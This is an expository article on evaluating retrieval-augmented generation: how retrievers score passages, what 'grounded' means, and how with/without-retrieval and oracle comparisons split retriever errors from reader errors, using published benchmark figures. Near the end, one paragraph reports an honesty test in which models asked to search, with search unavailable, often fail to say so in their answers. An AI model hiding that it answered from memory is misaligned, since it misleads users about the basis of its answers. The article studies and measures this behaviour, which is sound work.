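# Does retrieval ground language-model answers in evidence? Separating retriever errors from reader errors

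## How a retrieve-then-read system works and what "grounded" means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model can also answer without documents, using what it learned in training. Researchers call this a parametric-only or closed-book answer, because the knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives several reasons not to rely on such answers. Models make up plausible facts, often stating them with complete confidence. Their knowledge stops at the date of training, and their training data should not include private material such as a firm's contracts or a patient's records. Retrieval addresses missing and outdated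 knowledge directly by giving the model the right document. It is less clear whether retrieval also stops the model from making things up, because that depends on how the model uses the document.

A retrieve-then-read system has two main components. The retriever takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents from the collection. The reader, a language model, takes the question and the retrieved documents and writes the answer. Many recent papers call the reader by a newer name, the generator.

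### One question through the system

In an invented example, a user asks, "When did the Tarn Street Bridge open?" The answer, 1932, appears on one page of a town archive.

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document in the archive into passages, often of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). The retriever searches these passages rather than whole documents, so where the cuts fall affects what it can find. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that fixed-length windows cut text in the middle of a thought. If the cut falls just before the sentence "It carried its first traffic in June 1932", the passage with the date no longer names the bridge, and a retriever has little to connect that passage with the question.

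When the question arrives, the retriever scores the passages against it. The classic method is word matching, and its standard formula is BM25, which grew out of the probabilistic theory of search that *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* covers. For each word of the query, BM25 multiplies the rarity of the word in the collection by a measure of how often the word occurs in the passage, and adds up the results:

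score = sum over query words of log(N / df) × tf / (k × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg) + tf)

N is the number of passages, df the number that contain the word, tf the word's count in this passage, L the passage's length and Lavg the average length. The constants k and b are usually about 1.2 to 2 and 0.75. If "Tarn" occurs in 100 of a million passages and "bridge" in 10,000, their rarity weights are 4 and 2, using base-10 logarithms. A word found in every passage has a weight of 0. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With k at 1.2, in a passage of average length, one occurrence counts 0.45 and ten count 0.89. So a passage with "Tarn" once and "bridge" once scores about 2.7 on those two words, and beats a passage with "bridge" ten times and no "Tarn", which scores about 1.8. An index that lists the passages containing each word makes the scoring fast. The method's weakness is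 that it counts only exact words. A 1928 newspaper notice that bids for the Tarn Street Bridge would open in March contains "open". The passage with the answer has "carried its first traffic" instead, so the notice may well outrank it.

Embedding-based retrieval is meant to match texts by meaning instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and training adjusts the network so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar lists. In the usual design, which *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) helped to establish, one encoder handles queries and another handles passages. The system embeds every passage once and stores the results, so it only has to embed the question when one arrives. It then scores each passage by the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.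 This lets "open" match "carried its first traffic". Newer encoders are adapted language models; the *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) family, for example, comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The drawback of encoding the question and passage separately is that fine interactions between their words get lost, so a passage about the opening of a different bridge can score very well.

Many systems run both word matching and embeddings and merge the rankings, because the two methods fail on different queries. Word matching is often safer for proper names and identifiers, as Tang and colleagues note, while embeddings handle paraphrase better. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together and reorders only the top-ranked candidates.

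In the last step, the system puts the top few passages into the reader's prompt, followed by an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question" and then the question. The reader writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on both the whole prompt and the reader's parameters. The reader can therefore still produce a date that it learned in training, even when instructed to rely only on the passages.

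### Scoring the retriever on its own

Two common measures of a retriever are recall at k and normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Recall at k is the share of the needed documents that appear among the top k results. nDCG also accounts for their order. It gives each result credit for its relevance, divides that credit by log2(rank + 1), adds up the discounted credits, and divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering.

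Suppose the question is now how many years passed between the council's approval of the bridge and its opening. The collection has exactly two relevant documents, one giving the approval date and the other the opening date. The retriever returns five documents, with the relevant ones at ranks 2 and 4.

| Rank | Needed? | Credit after discount | Recall at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
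| 2 | yes | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | yes | 0.43 | 1 |
| 5 | no | 0 | 1 |

The credits add up to 1.06. With the needed documents at ranks 1 and 2 they would have come to 1.63, so nDCG at 5 is 1.06 / 1.63, or 0.65. Recall at 5 is a perfect 1 in either order. (In this example a document either counts or does not, but nDCG also works with grades of relevance, say from 0 to 3.)

For diagnosing a wrong answer, recall is usually the more useful measure, provided that k is the number of documents the reader receives. If the prompt has room for only three, the reader gets one of the two dates, which halves recall but is not enough for even half an answer. Neither measure reflects how misleading the unneeded documents are. The notice about bids is a distractor, a document that resembles the question's subject but does not help to answer it. If a soup recipe took its place, both scores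 would stay the same, though the reader's task would be easier.

### Where the design came from and how agents changed it

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name and described its system as a pairing of two memories. The parametric memory was BART-large, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. The non-parametric memory was an index of Wikipedia as of December 2018, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A developer could inspect this index or replace it with a newer one. The retriever used two encoders, and Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder together with the generator on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which passage to retrieve.

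Their system did not paste all the passages into one prompt. The generator took the question with one passage at a time, and the system combined the resulting probabilities, weighting each passage by the retriever's confidence in it:

p(answer | question) ≈ sum over the top k passages of p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

A second version of the system computed this sum separately for each token, so different words in an answer could draw on different passages.

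Most later systems are simpler. Tang and colleagues describe pasting the passages into the prompt as the default, and it works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including models whose parameters the user cannot access. But unlike the 2020 formula, which gives every passage an explicit weight, this method leaves no record of which passage, if any, affected the answer.

By 2026 the order of steps has also become less fixed. In a search agent, the reader writes its own queries and keeps searching until it settles on an answer. Tang and colleagues call a system a pipeline if the designer sets the sequence in advance, including any loops, and an agent if the model chooses as it runs whether to search, for what, and how often. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues built a test collection for such agents and gave each model a retriever as a tool. Every search returned the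 first 512 tokens of each of five documents. They fixed the collection at about 100,000 documents because the documents and ranking method behind a commercial web search are hidden and change over time, which makes it impossible to work out how much the retriever contributed to the result.

In the simplest pipeline, the user's question is the query and whole passages go into the prompt, so a failed search points to the retriever or to a gap in the collection. An agent makes retriever errors harder to separate from reader errors because it both writes the queries and reads the results. One also has to check its queries, since a retriever that works correctly can return the wrong documents for a bad query. The cut to 512 tokens also makes errors harder to attribute. Documents in that collection average more than 5,000 words, so the retriever can rank the right one first while the paragraph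 with the answer never reaches the reader.

### Correct, supported and used

When people call an answer "grounded," they may mean that it is true, that a document supports it, or that the model got it from that document. An answer can meet one of these conditions without meeting all three.

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, and supported if it follows from the text of a given document. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test of support. A statement s passes for a source P if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Their example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the paragraph doesn't give his age, because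 the listener can work it out from the dates. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the statement is true, and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter.

A system used a document if changing that document would have changed the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" to mean support alone, so a high faithfulness score often doesn't measure whether the document was used.

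The bridge question shows that an answer can be correct but unsupported by the retrieved text. Suppose the retriever returns only the 1928 notice about bids, and the reader answers "1932". The date is correct, but the notice gives no basis for it, so the model either learned it in training or guessed. A user who checks the notice can't confirm the answer or tell it from an invented one.

Suppose the archive page has a typo, 1923 instead of 1932. The retriever returns the page and the reader answers "1923". The page supports this answer, and the reader took it from the page, but it is false. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a model can be well grounded and still be wrong". Both components worked correctly and the error is in the collection, so a better retriever would only return the false date more reliably.

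In the final case, the page is correct. The retriever returns it, and the reader writes "1932" and cites it. But the reader had learned the date in training and would have written "1932" whatever the page contained. The answer is correct and the page supports it, but the reader did not use the page. Wallat and colleagues call this kind of citation post-rationalization. The output looks the same as an answer that the reader took from the page.

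Answering from memory is hardly a defect in this case, since the user gets the right date and a page that confirms it. It becomes a problem when the document and the training data disagree, because a legislature has amended the law or a shop has changed its prices, and the model still gives the old answer. Keeping up with such changes was much of the reason for adding retrieval. "Grounded" is therefore best reserved for answers that the retrieved documents support and that the model used those documents to produce. In this sense the false "1923" is grounded, and the "1932" from memory is not.

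Use is also the hardest of the three to establish. Checking support only requires comparing the answer with the document, but checking use requires changing the document and running the system again, because use is a claim about what the system would have answered with a different document. This test can still miss use. For example, if two retrieved passages both contain the date, changing one may not change the answer, even though the reader relied on both.

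Wrong answers also need to be separated by cause. In a retrieval miss, the documents given to the reader lack the information needed to answer, as when the prompt contains the notice about bids but nothing on the opening. In a reader error, the documents contain that information but the reader still answers wrongly, as when it has the right page but copies the date of the council's approval. The boundary depends on what counts as enough information, which researchers have formalized as "sufficient context". A retrieval miss need not lead to a false answer, because the reader can abstain by replying that it does not know. If it invents a date instead, the search failed first, and the reader then failed to abstain.

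The usual score, the share of final answers that are right, doesn't show whether retrieval makes answers more grounded or only more often correct, or which component failed when an answer is wrong. As Tang and colleagues observe, it lumps together cases where the reader ignored the evidence and cases where the retriever never found it, and a right answer may come entirely from what the model learned in training. They credit retrieval with a right answer only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer.

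## Comparing answers with and without retrieval

The simplest way to find out what retrieval contributes is to ask a model the same questions with and without retrieved documents and compare the scores.

Each question then falls into one of four groups. The model is right both times, wrong both times, right only with the documents (a rescue), or right only without them (a loss). The difference between the two scores is

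change in accuracy = share of questions rescued − share of questions lost

If retrieval raises accuracy by 5 points, it may have corrected 5 answers per hundred questions and made none wrong, or corrected 25 and made 20 wrong. Many papers report only the scores with and without retrieval, which hides how many correct answers became wrong.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp-Plus, the test collection that Chen and colleagues made for search agents, suits this comparison well. Its questions are very hard to answer from memory, and people have checked that it contains the evidence needed to answer them. The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Their answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. The answer to one is the title of a publication on bread-making, and the only clues are a few themes, a latest possible date and some career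 details of its three co-authors.

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no documents, so Chen and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, each question with its answer and told it to search the web for pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 returned nothing usable and another 137 because at least one of the pages failed to download, which left 1,005.

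Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest. They had to mark the words in the document that justified each clue, then decide whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. When o3's pages weren't enough, the annotators searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed.

Searching would be too easy if the collection contained only evidence, so the team added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent those to Google, and added the pages that came back. Such a page may match one clue in the question but not help with the rest. The final collection has 100,195 documents. An average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer itself, and 76 distractors. Some distractors may contain unlabeled evidence, because nobody could check every distractor against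 every question. The collection may also over-represent pages that o3 finds easily.

The table compares each model's accuracy with no retriever and with the best retriever that Chen and colleagues tried, the largest Qwen3 embedding model. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Model | Right with no retriever | Right with best retriever | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 70.12% | 43.9 |
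| o3 | 19.52% | 63.49% | 44.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.13% | 42.89% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.69% | 36.75% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 35.42% | 31.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.47% | 28.67% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96% | 10.36% | 9.4 |

All of these models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, but the table shows how large the effect of retrieval can be. GPT-4.1 answered about 32 of the 830 questions from memory and 294 with the retriever. The gain also depends on how much a model searches. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and GPT-4.1 about 9. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one, although its prompt included an instruction to use the search tool, and this partly explains its small gain.

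Chen and colleagues also prompted most of the models to state their confidence. GPT-4.1's calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 74% without documents. Since the model got only 4% of the questions right, nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence. With documents, the error fell to 55%, which is still bad.

### When the model has already seen the questions

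GPT-5 and o3 were the only models in the comparison to reach 8% without a retriever. Chen and colleagues warn that these two models may have been trained on BrowseComp. The scores are only circumstantial evidence of this, because a model that knows more would also score higher. But the questions are obscure by design, so broader knowledge seems less likely to explain the gap.

If the models did see the questions, memorized answers raise their scores without documents, which makes retrieval look less useful than it is. Memorization can also raise their scores with documents, because an agent that has memorized an answer can search for it by name instead of working it out. GPT-4.1's gain of 31.6 points is therefore cleaner evidence for retrieval than GPT-5's larger gain of 43.9.

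Test answers can also leak into the documents. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many disciplines, had leaked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone. An agent with live web access can find such a page and copy the answer. Its answer would be grounded, but the score would not measure the agent's ability to find and combine evidence. A fixed collection at least keeps new leaks out, and researchers can inspect it for old ones.

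How much retrieval helps depends on both the questions and the model, so there is no general figure for the gain. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) reports 40% accuracy without retrieval and 66% with retrieval in several steps on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several sources. This 26-point gain is smaller than most in the table, partly because the model could already answer so many of the questions without retrieval.

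### Wrong answers and abstentions

Accuracy counts "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as the same failure, so it can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, but o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%.

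The same thing can happen when a single model gets documents. It starts answering questions that it used to decline, some correctly and some falsely. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted correct answers, false answers and abstentions. With documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

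Joren and colleagues see this as a loss of the ability to abstain when appropriate, and suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Gemini's figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The paper does not name a dataset beside the three pairs of figures, but elsewhere it gives Gemini's abstention rate as 100% on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A model with no access to current information has good reason to decline such questions. FreshQA also comes with web pages chosen to support the answers. A model judge found that these pages held enough information for 77.4% of the questions, so a reader that abstained exactly when the information was insufficient would have declined 22.6%. If Gemini's 18.6% is also from FreshQA, most of the fall in abstention is desirable.

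Their results for two small models are more informative because they include the full breakdown for two datasets. Each Musique question is a chain of two to four simpler ones, and many HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A retriever supplied the HotpotQA passages, but the Musique passages came with the dataset, so the Musique rows measure the effect of providing documents rather than of searching for them.

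| Model and dataset | Documents | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | no | 2.8% | 76.4% | 20.8% |
| | yes | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | no | 18.8% | 57.0% | 24.2% |
| | yes | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | no | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| | yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | no | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
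| | yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

With retrieval, right answers rose in all four comparisons. Wrong answers rose in only one, Llama on Musique, where abstentions fell by 22.8 points, right answers rose by 16.8 and wrong answers rose by 6.

In the exceptional case, Llama on Musique, the model answered 23.6% of the questions without documents, and 88% of those answers were wrong. With documents it answered 46.4%, and 58% of those answers were wrong. A user would therefore see more false answers with documents, though each answer would be more likely to be true. Which matters more depends on how much harm a false answer does. Providing documents is clearly better if someone checks every answer before acting on it, but if nobody checks, the model may do less harm without them because it leaves most questions unanswered.

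### Browsing on and off in newer models

Chatbot developers can run the same comparison by switching web browsing on and off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of false claims with and without browsing on three sets of prompts that call for long answers. Two sets come from LongFact, one on concepts and one on objects such as people and places. The third, FActScore, asks for biographies.

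| Prompts | GPT-5 (thinking), browsing off | GPT-5 (thinking), browsing on | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced the error rate for both models on every set. It removed about three quarters of the errors on biographies and between 24% and 43% on LongFact. The choice of model mattered more than browsing, though. On all three sets, OpenAI measured a lower error rate for GPT-5 without browsing than for o3 with browsing. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that an answer came from documents, since GPT-5 got most of these claims right from memory.

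Citations are a harder test of memory, because a reference is useless unless the title, authors and year all match. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, from Human Progress, reprints a *Nature* article in which a researcher reports that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong. That was about half as many as GPT-4o got wrong.

OpenAI's later tests use prompts closer to what people ask ChatGPT. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of false claims, with browsing on, was below 1% in each of five domains, including law, finance and current events. A model with web access graded the claims. This makes the effect of browsing harder to measure, because the grader and GPT-5.2 Thinking search the same web. If a false page ranks highly, both may accept it, and the error will count as a correct claim.

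The 2026 reports focus more on comparing each model with its predecessor. For ChatGPT's August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports factual error rates for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly 60% lower than those for GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. A comparison between two models can't show how much of that drop comes from better searching rather than better memory or more careful wording.

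Removing search can also test a model's honesty. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes giving models a task that would normally require search while the search tool is unavailable. The score is how often the model fails to admit in its final message that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Searches sometimes fail in deployed systems too, and a user who expects a searched answer may then get one from the model's memory without knowing it.

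### When documents help little or do harm

Retrieval helps most when the model knows little about a subject. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* using PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, measured by views of each subject's Wikipedia page. Answers from memory were much worse for little-known subjects, because these appear rarely in training data, and retrieval improved those answers most. For famous subjects, which appear often, retrieval helped less and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. OpenAI's large gain on biographies may be an example of this, since many people with biographies are not famous.

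But documents about obscure subjects can help only if the collection contains them. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested retrieval with 500 PopQA questions about little-known subjects, using a collection with about 2% of English Wikipedia. None of the retrieval methods found a passage with the answer to any of them. A firm that searches only its own files can have the same problem, because the questions that most need retrieval are often the ones its files don't cover.

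Popularity is an indirect measure of what a model knows. Pandey used a direct one: he put each question to the model without documents and called it known if the model got it right. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 18.5% of the questions were known. With passages from an embedding-based retriever, its accuracy on the unknown questions rose from 0 to 8.0%, and on the known ones it fell from 100% to 48.8%. The two effects combine into a net change in accuracy:

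0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

Retrieval made this model slightly worse overall, because the heavy losses on a few questions outweighed the small gains on many. If the rates of loss and gain stayed the same, retrieval would break even when the model knew the answers to 13.5% of the questions, and would make the model worse above that share.

The losses are real, but the figures overstate them for most practical systems. Pandey selected the known questions because the model got them right, including any lucky guesses, so their score starts at 100% and can only fall. He also required an exact match with the reference answer, which penalizes a reader that writes a full sentence instead of a name, as it may do when given documents. Above all, the retriever was weak. Its top five passages contained the answer for only 16.3% of the questions, so the reader mostly got distractors.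 But when Pandey supplied passages that contained the answer, the model still lost 41.6 points on the known questions.

Telling a 3-billion-parameter model that it could ignore the documents barely improved its accuracy in Pandey's test of 200 questions. The model got 12.0% right when told to answer from the context, 12.5% when told to use the context only if it helped, and 19.5% with no documents.

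The effect of retrieval on Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy depends heavily on the rest of the system. In Pandey's test on 200 ordinary search questions, retrieval lowered accuracy from 24.0% to 17.5%. In Joren and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, retrieval raised it from 18.8% to 36.8%. The tests differed in their questions and in nearly everything else. Pandey searched a small sample of Wikipedia, while Joren and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of it and used a model judge, which accepts a right answer in different words. Neither result alone shows whether a model of this size can use documents.

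Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrustMargin* that the same retrieval method improved answers on one set of questions and worsened them on another. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the top 20 passages from a BM25 search. On 2WikiMQA, where questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, retrieval raised the model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 31.0 to 34.3. On CWQA, a set of complex web questions, retrieval lowered F1 from 43.5 to 38.3. The average over both sets fell only from 37.3 to 36.3, because the gain on 2WikiMQA offset much of the loss on CWQA.

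In fact it changed many answers, in both directions. Xu and colleagues showed this by keeping both answers to each question and choosing between them with a score built from the model's own probabilities:

M = [log p(R | question) − log p(D | question)] + 0.5 × [b(R) − b(D)]

b(y) = log p(y | question, passages) − log p(y | passages)

R is the answer with documents, D is the direct answer from memory, and each log probability is averaged per token. The first bracket is strongly negative when R is much less likely than D under the model without the passages. The second measures whether the question and passages together favour R, after subtracting how likely each answer is from the passages alone. Without that subtraction, a name that appears often in the passages would look well supported. The program picks R if M is above −1.5 and D otherwise. This raised the average F1 to 42.6, more than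 5 points above either set of answers alone. The documents had been supplying useful answers, but losses on other questions had cancelled out the gains.

### Why a gain in accuracy does not show grounding

The scores with and without retrieval limit how much memory can explain. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 answered 26.18% of the questions correctly without a retriever and 70.12% with one. It therefore answered at least 43.9% of the questions correctly only with retrieval, and at most 37% of its correct answers with retrieval are ones it might have given anyway. For GPT-4.1 that share is at most 11%, so its gain is stronger evidence that the search mattered.

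But a rescue isn't necessarily a grounded answer. Besides the documents, GPT-5 with a retriever had about 22 rounds of searching in which to reconsider and rule out candidates. A document may also mention a name that the model then connects with something from training, and more attempts produce more lucky guesses. Even after excluding questions that the models could answer without documents, Joren and colleagues found that models gave right answers when the documents lacked the necessary information.

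The comparison also misses some grounded answers. If the reader copies the false "1923" from the archive page on the Tarn Street Bridge, its answer is grounded but lowers the score. If the reader could give the right date without retrieval but takes it from a correct page, its answer is grounded but the score stays the same.

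## Giving the reader the right documents

In an oracle experiment, researchers take the retriever out of the system and hand the reader documents that they already know contain the evidence, known as the oracle context. With no search to go wrong, every wrong answer that remains counts as a reader error. Comparing this score with the score from ordinary retrieval splits a system's failures into two parts:

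100% − ordinary accuracy = (oracle accuracy − ordinary accuracy) + (100% − oracle accuracy)

The difference between oracle and ordinary accuracy is the most that better retrieval could add, and the errors that remain with oracle documents are reader errors. This split is accurate only if the reader handles a clean set of documents and real search results equally well.

### GPT-4.1 with all the evidence

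BrowseComp-Plus suits this method because annotators have marked the evidence documents for each question. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all of these documents, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. When it had to search, it answered 35.42% correctly with the largest Qwen3 embedding model and 14.58% with BM25. With the Qwen3 model, it failed on 64.6% of the questions. By the formula, retrieval accounts for 58.1 points of that and the reader for 6.5. With BM25, retrieval accounts for 78.9 points and the reader still accounts for 6.5.

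The 6.5 points correspond to 54 questions. A missing document would also look like a reader error here, so annotators checked each failure. They confirmed that the documents were enough to answer the questions and traced all the failures to faulty reasoning by GPT-4.1.

The 58 points are harder to interpret because the retriever was not the only thing limiting GPT-4.1's accuracy. In the ordinary runs, the model received only the first 512 tokens of each document. When Chen and colleagues let it open whole documents, its accuracy with the same retriever rose to 43.61%, so about 8 of the 58 points came from cutting the documents short. GPT-4.1 also wrote its own queries and decided when to stop searching. Over a whole run, it retrieved 37% of the evidence documents, while GPT-5 retrieved 79% with the same retriever and collection. GPT-4.1 would therefore benefit from writing better queries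 and more of them, as well as from a better retriever.

### When reading is the harder part

BrowseComp questions are hard to research but fairly easy to answer once someone has found the evidence. FRAMES, which Krishna and colleagues first released in 2024, puts more weight on reasoning. Each of its 824 questions needs at least two Wikipedia articles, and many also need a calculation or a figure from a table. To answer one, the reader must find the year North America's largest country was founded, add five and write the result as a Roman numeral.

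Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of these questions correctly from memory, 47.4% with the four articles that BM25 ranked highest, and 72.9% with all the articles the annotators used to write the question. By this comparison, retrieval accounts for 25.5 points of the error with BM25 and the reader for the other 27.1. About 80% of the errors with the annotators' articles were on questions that involve calculations, tables or a final step such as converting a number to Roman numerals.

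The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 14.5 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro when both answered without documents, but only 6.4 points lower when both were given the oracle articles. Much of the gap therefore came from missing facts, which documents can supply.

A model can sometimes exceed its oracle score. When Krishna and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write queries over five rounds of search, it reached 66% overall and beat its oracle score on numerical questions. The extra articles may have directly stated some figures that the model had to work out from the oracle articles.

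*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with current models. Its 1,452 test questions concern charts, tables and page layouts in PDF files, and the oracle context consists of images of the pages that annotators marked as evidence. A model judge graded the answers and gave half credit for partly correct ones.

| Model | No document | Top three pages | Whole document | Evidence pages only |
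|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 74.9% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 51.7% | 46.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% | 39.1% |

Retrieval errors lower Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 7 points, and reader errors lower it by about 18. Retrieval is easy here because the retriever only has to find pages within one known document, and the chart questions use single-page documents, so it always returns the right page. But 18 points is a large reader error for one of the strongest models available.

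"Reader error" covers several failures, and researchers can separate them by giving the model more help than just the right page. When Sourati and colleagues added hand-made transcriptions of the tables to the evidence pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. On tables in financial reports it rose from 27.7% to 68.5%, so in many of those cases the model had failed to read the table from the image. *DocScope* (2026) gave four models the right pages, then descriptions of where on the page to look, then the facts themselves, and concluded that extracting the facts was the main bottleneck.

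### A small-model study with a weak oracle

In a March 2026 study of small models, Pandey reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about readers. For the oracle part, he tested four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and half from HotpotQA. He searched his collection for a passage containing the text of each answer, found one for 756 questions, and put it first in the prompt. He again scored known and unknown questions separately, which keeps memory from inflating the score on the unknown ones.

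When the prompt contained the answer to an unknown question, the 7B model gave an exact match only 14.6% of the time. The rate was 12.8% for the 3B model, 10.0% for the 1.5B model and zero for the smallest. The 7B model had scored 8.0% with ordinary retrieval, so guaranteeing that the answer was in the prompt added less than 7 points. Pandey concludes that such models are limited by their ability to use the context and that better retrieval would help little.

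He also had a program classify all 2,588 failures that occurred with oracle passages. The largest category, "irrelevant generation" (text with no meaningful overlap with the passage), made up 61% of the 7B model's failures and all of the smallest model's. Refusals made up another 24% for the 7B model. Correct answers in the wrong form accounted for 7–8% of failures. Counting these as correct would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

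The main weakness is the oracle, because a passage can contain the text of an answer without answering the question. For example, the study classes a wrong reply to "Which country is the Jutland Peninsula in?" as irrelevant generation. A passage that mentions Denmark for some other reason would pass the string test, and a model that couldn't use it to answer the question would appear to have ignored the evidence. A refusal may even be the right response to such a passage.

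Pandey acknowledges that some of the mentions may be incidental, but reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of the passages changed the results by a point at most. The problem may be bigger than that, judging by other figures in the study. The collection holds only about 2% of Wikipedia, so the article that really answers a question is usually absent. The embedding-based retriever put a passage with the answer text in its top 20 for 38% of the Natural Questions items and 31% of the HotpotQA ones, although the collection contained such a passage for 76% of all the questions. The retriever may have been poor, but many of those passages probably also had little to do with the question. Many HotpotQA questions also need facts from two articles, so one passage is often not enough.

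The same 7B model does far better with passages chosen for relevance. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw the correct answer, to judge whether each passage was relevant. With one relevant passage among five, Qwen2.5-7B answered 79% to 83% of the questions correctly. Pandey's scores for known and unknown questions combine to about 23%:

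0.185 × 58.4 + 0.815 × 14.6 = 22.7%

Cuconasu and colleagues used simpler questions and a model judge that accepts paraphrases, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But they differ by more than 55 points, and looser scoring added only about 6 points in Pandey's data. A 7B model can evidently answer from a relevant passage most of the time. The 14.6% figure probably reflects many retrieval misses that were counted as reader errors. Chen and colleagues guarded against this mistake by having people check the evidence.

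### Adding back what the oracle removes

Even a good oracle makes reading too easy. In ordinary use, the evidence arrives among distractors, in a longer prompt and in no helpful order. If a reader fails because of this clutter, the simple formula blames the retriever, although the retriever found the evidence. The remedy is to test a mixed prompt that contains both the evidence and the distractors:

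oracle − ordinary = (oracle − mixed) + (mixed − ordinary)

Irrelevant documents cause the drop in performance from oracle to mixed, and missing evidence causes the drop from mixed to ordinary.

Sourati and colleagues measured these losses by splitting the questions according to whether the top three pages included all the evidence, leaving out the single-page chart questions. When retrieval succeeded, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the evidence pages alone, but they lost 35 to 39 points when an evidence page was missing, so most of the oracle gap for these models comes from failed searches.

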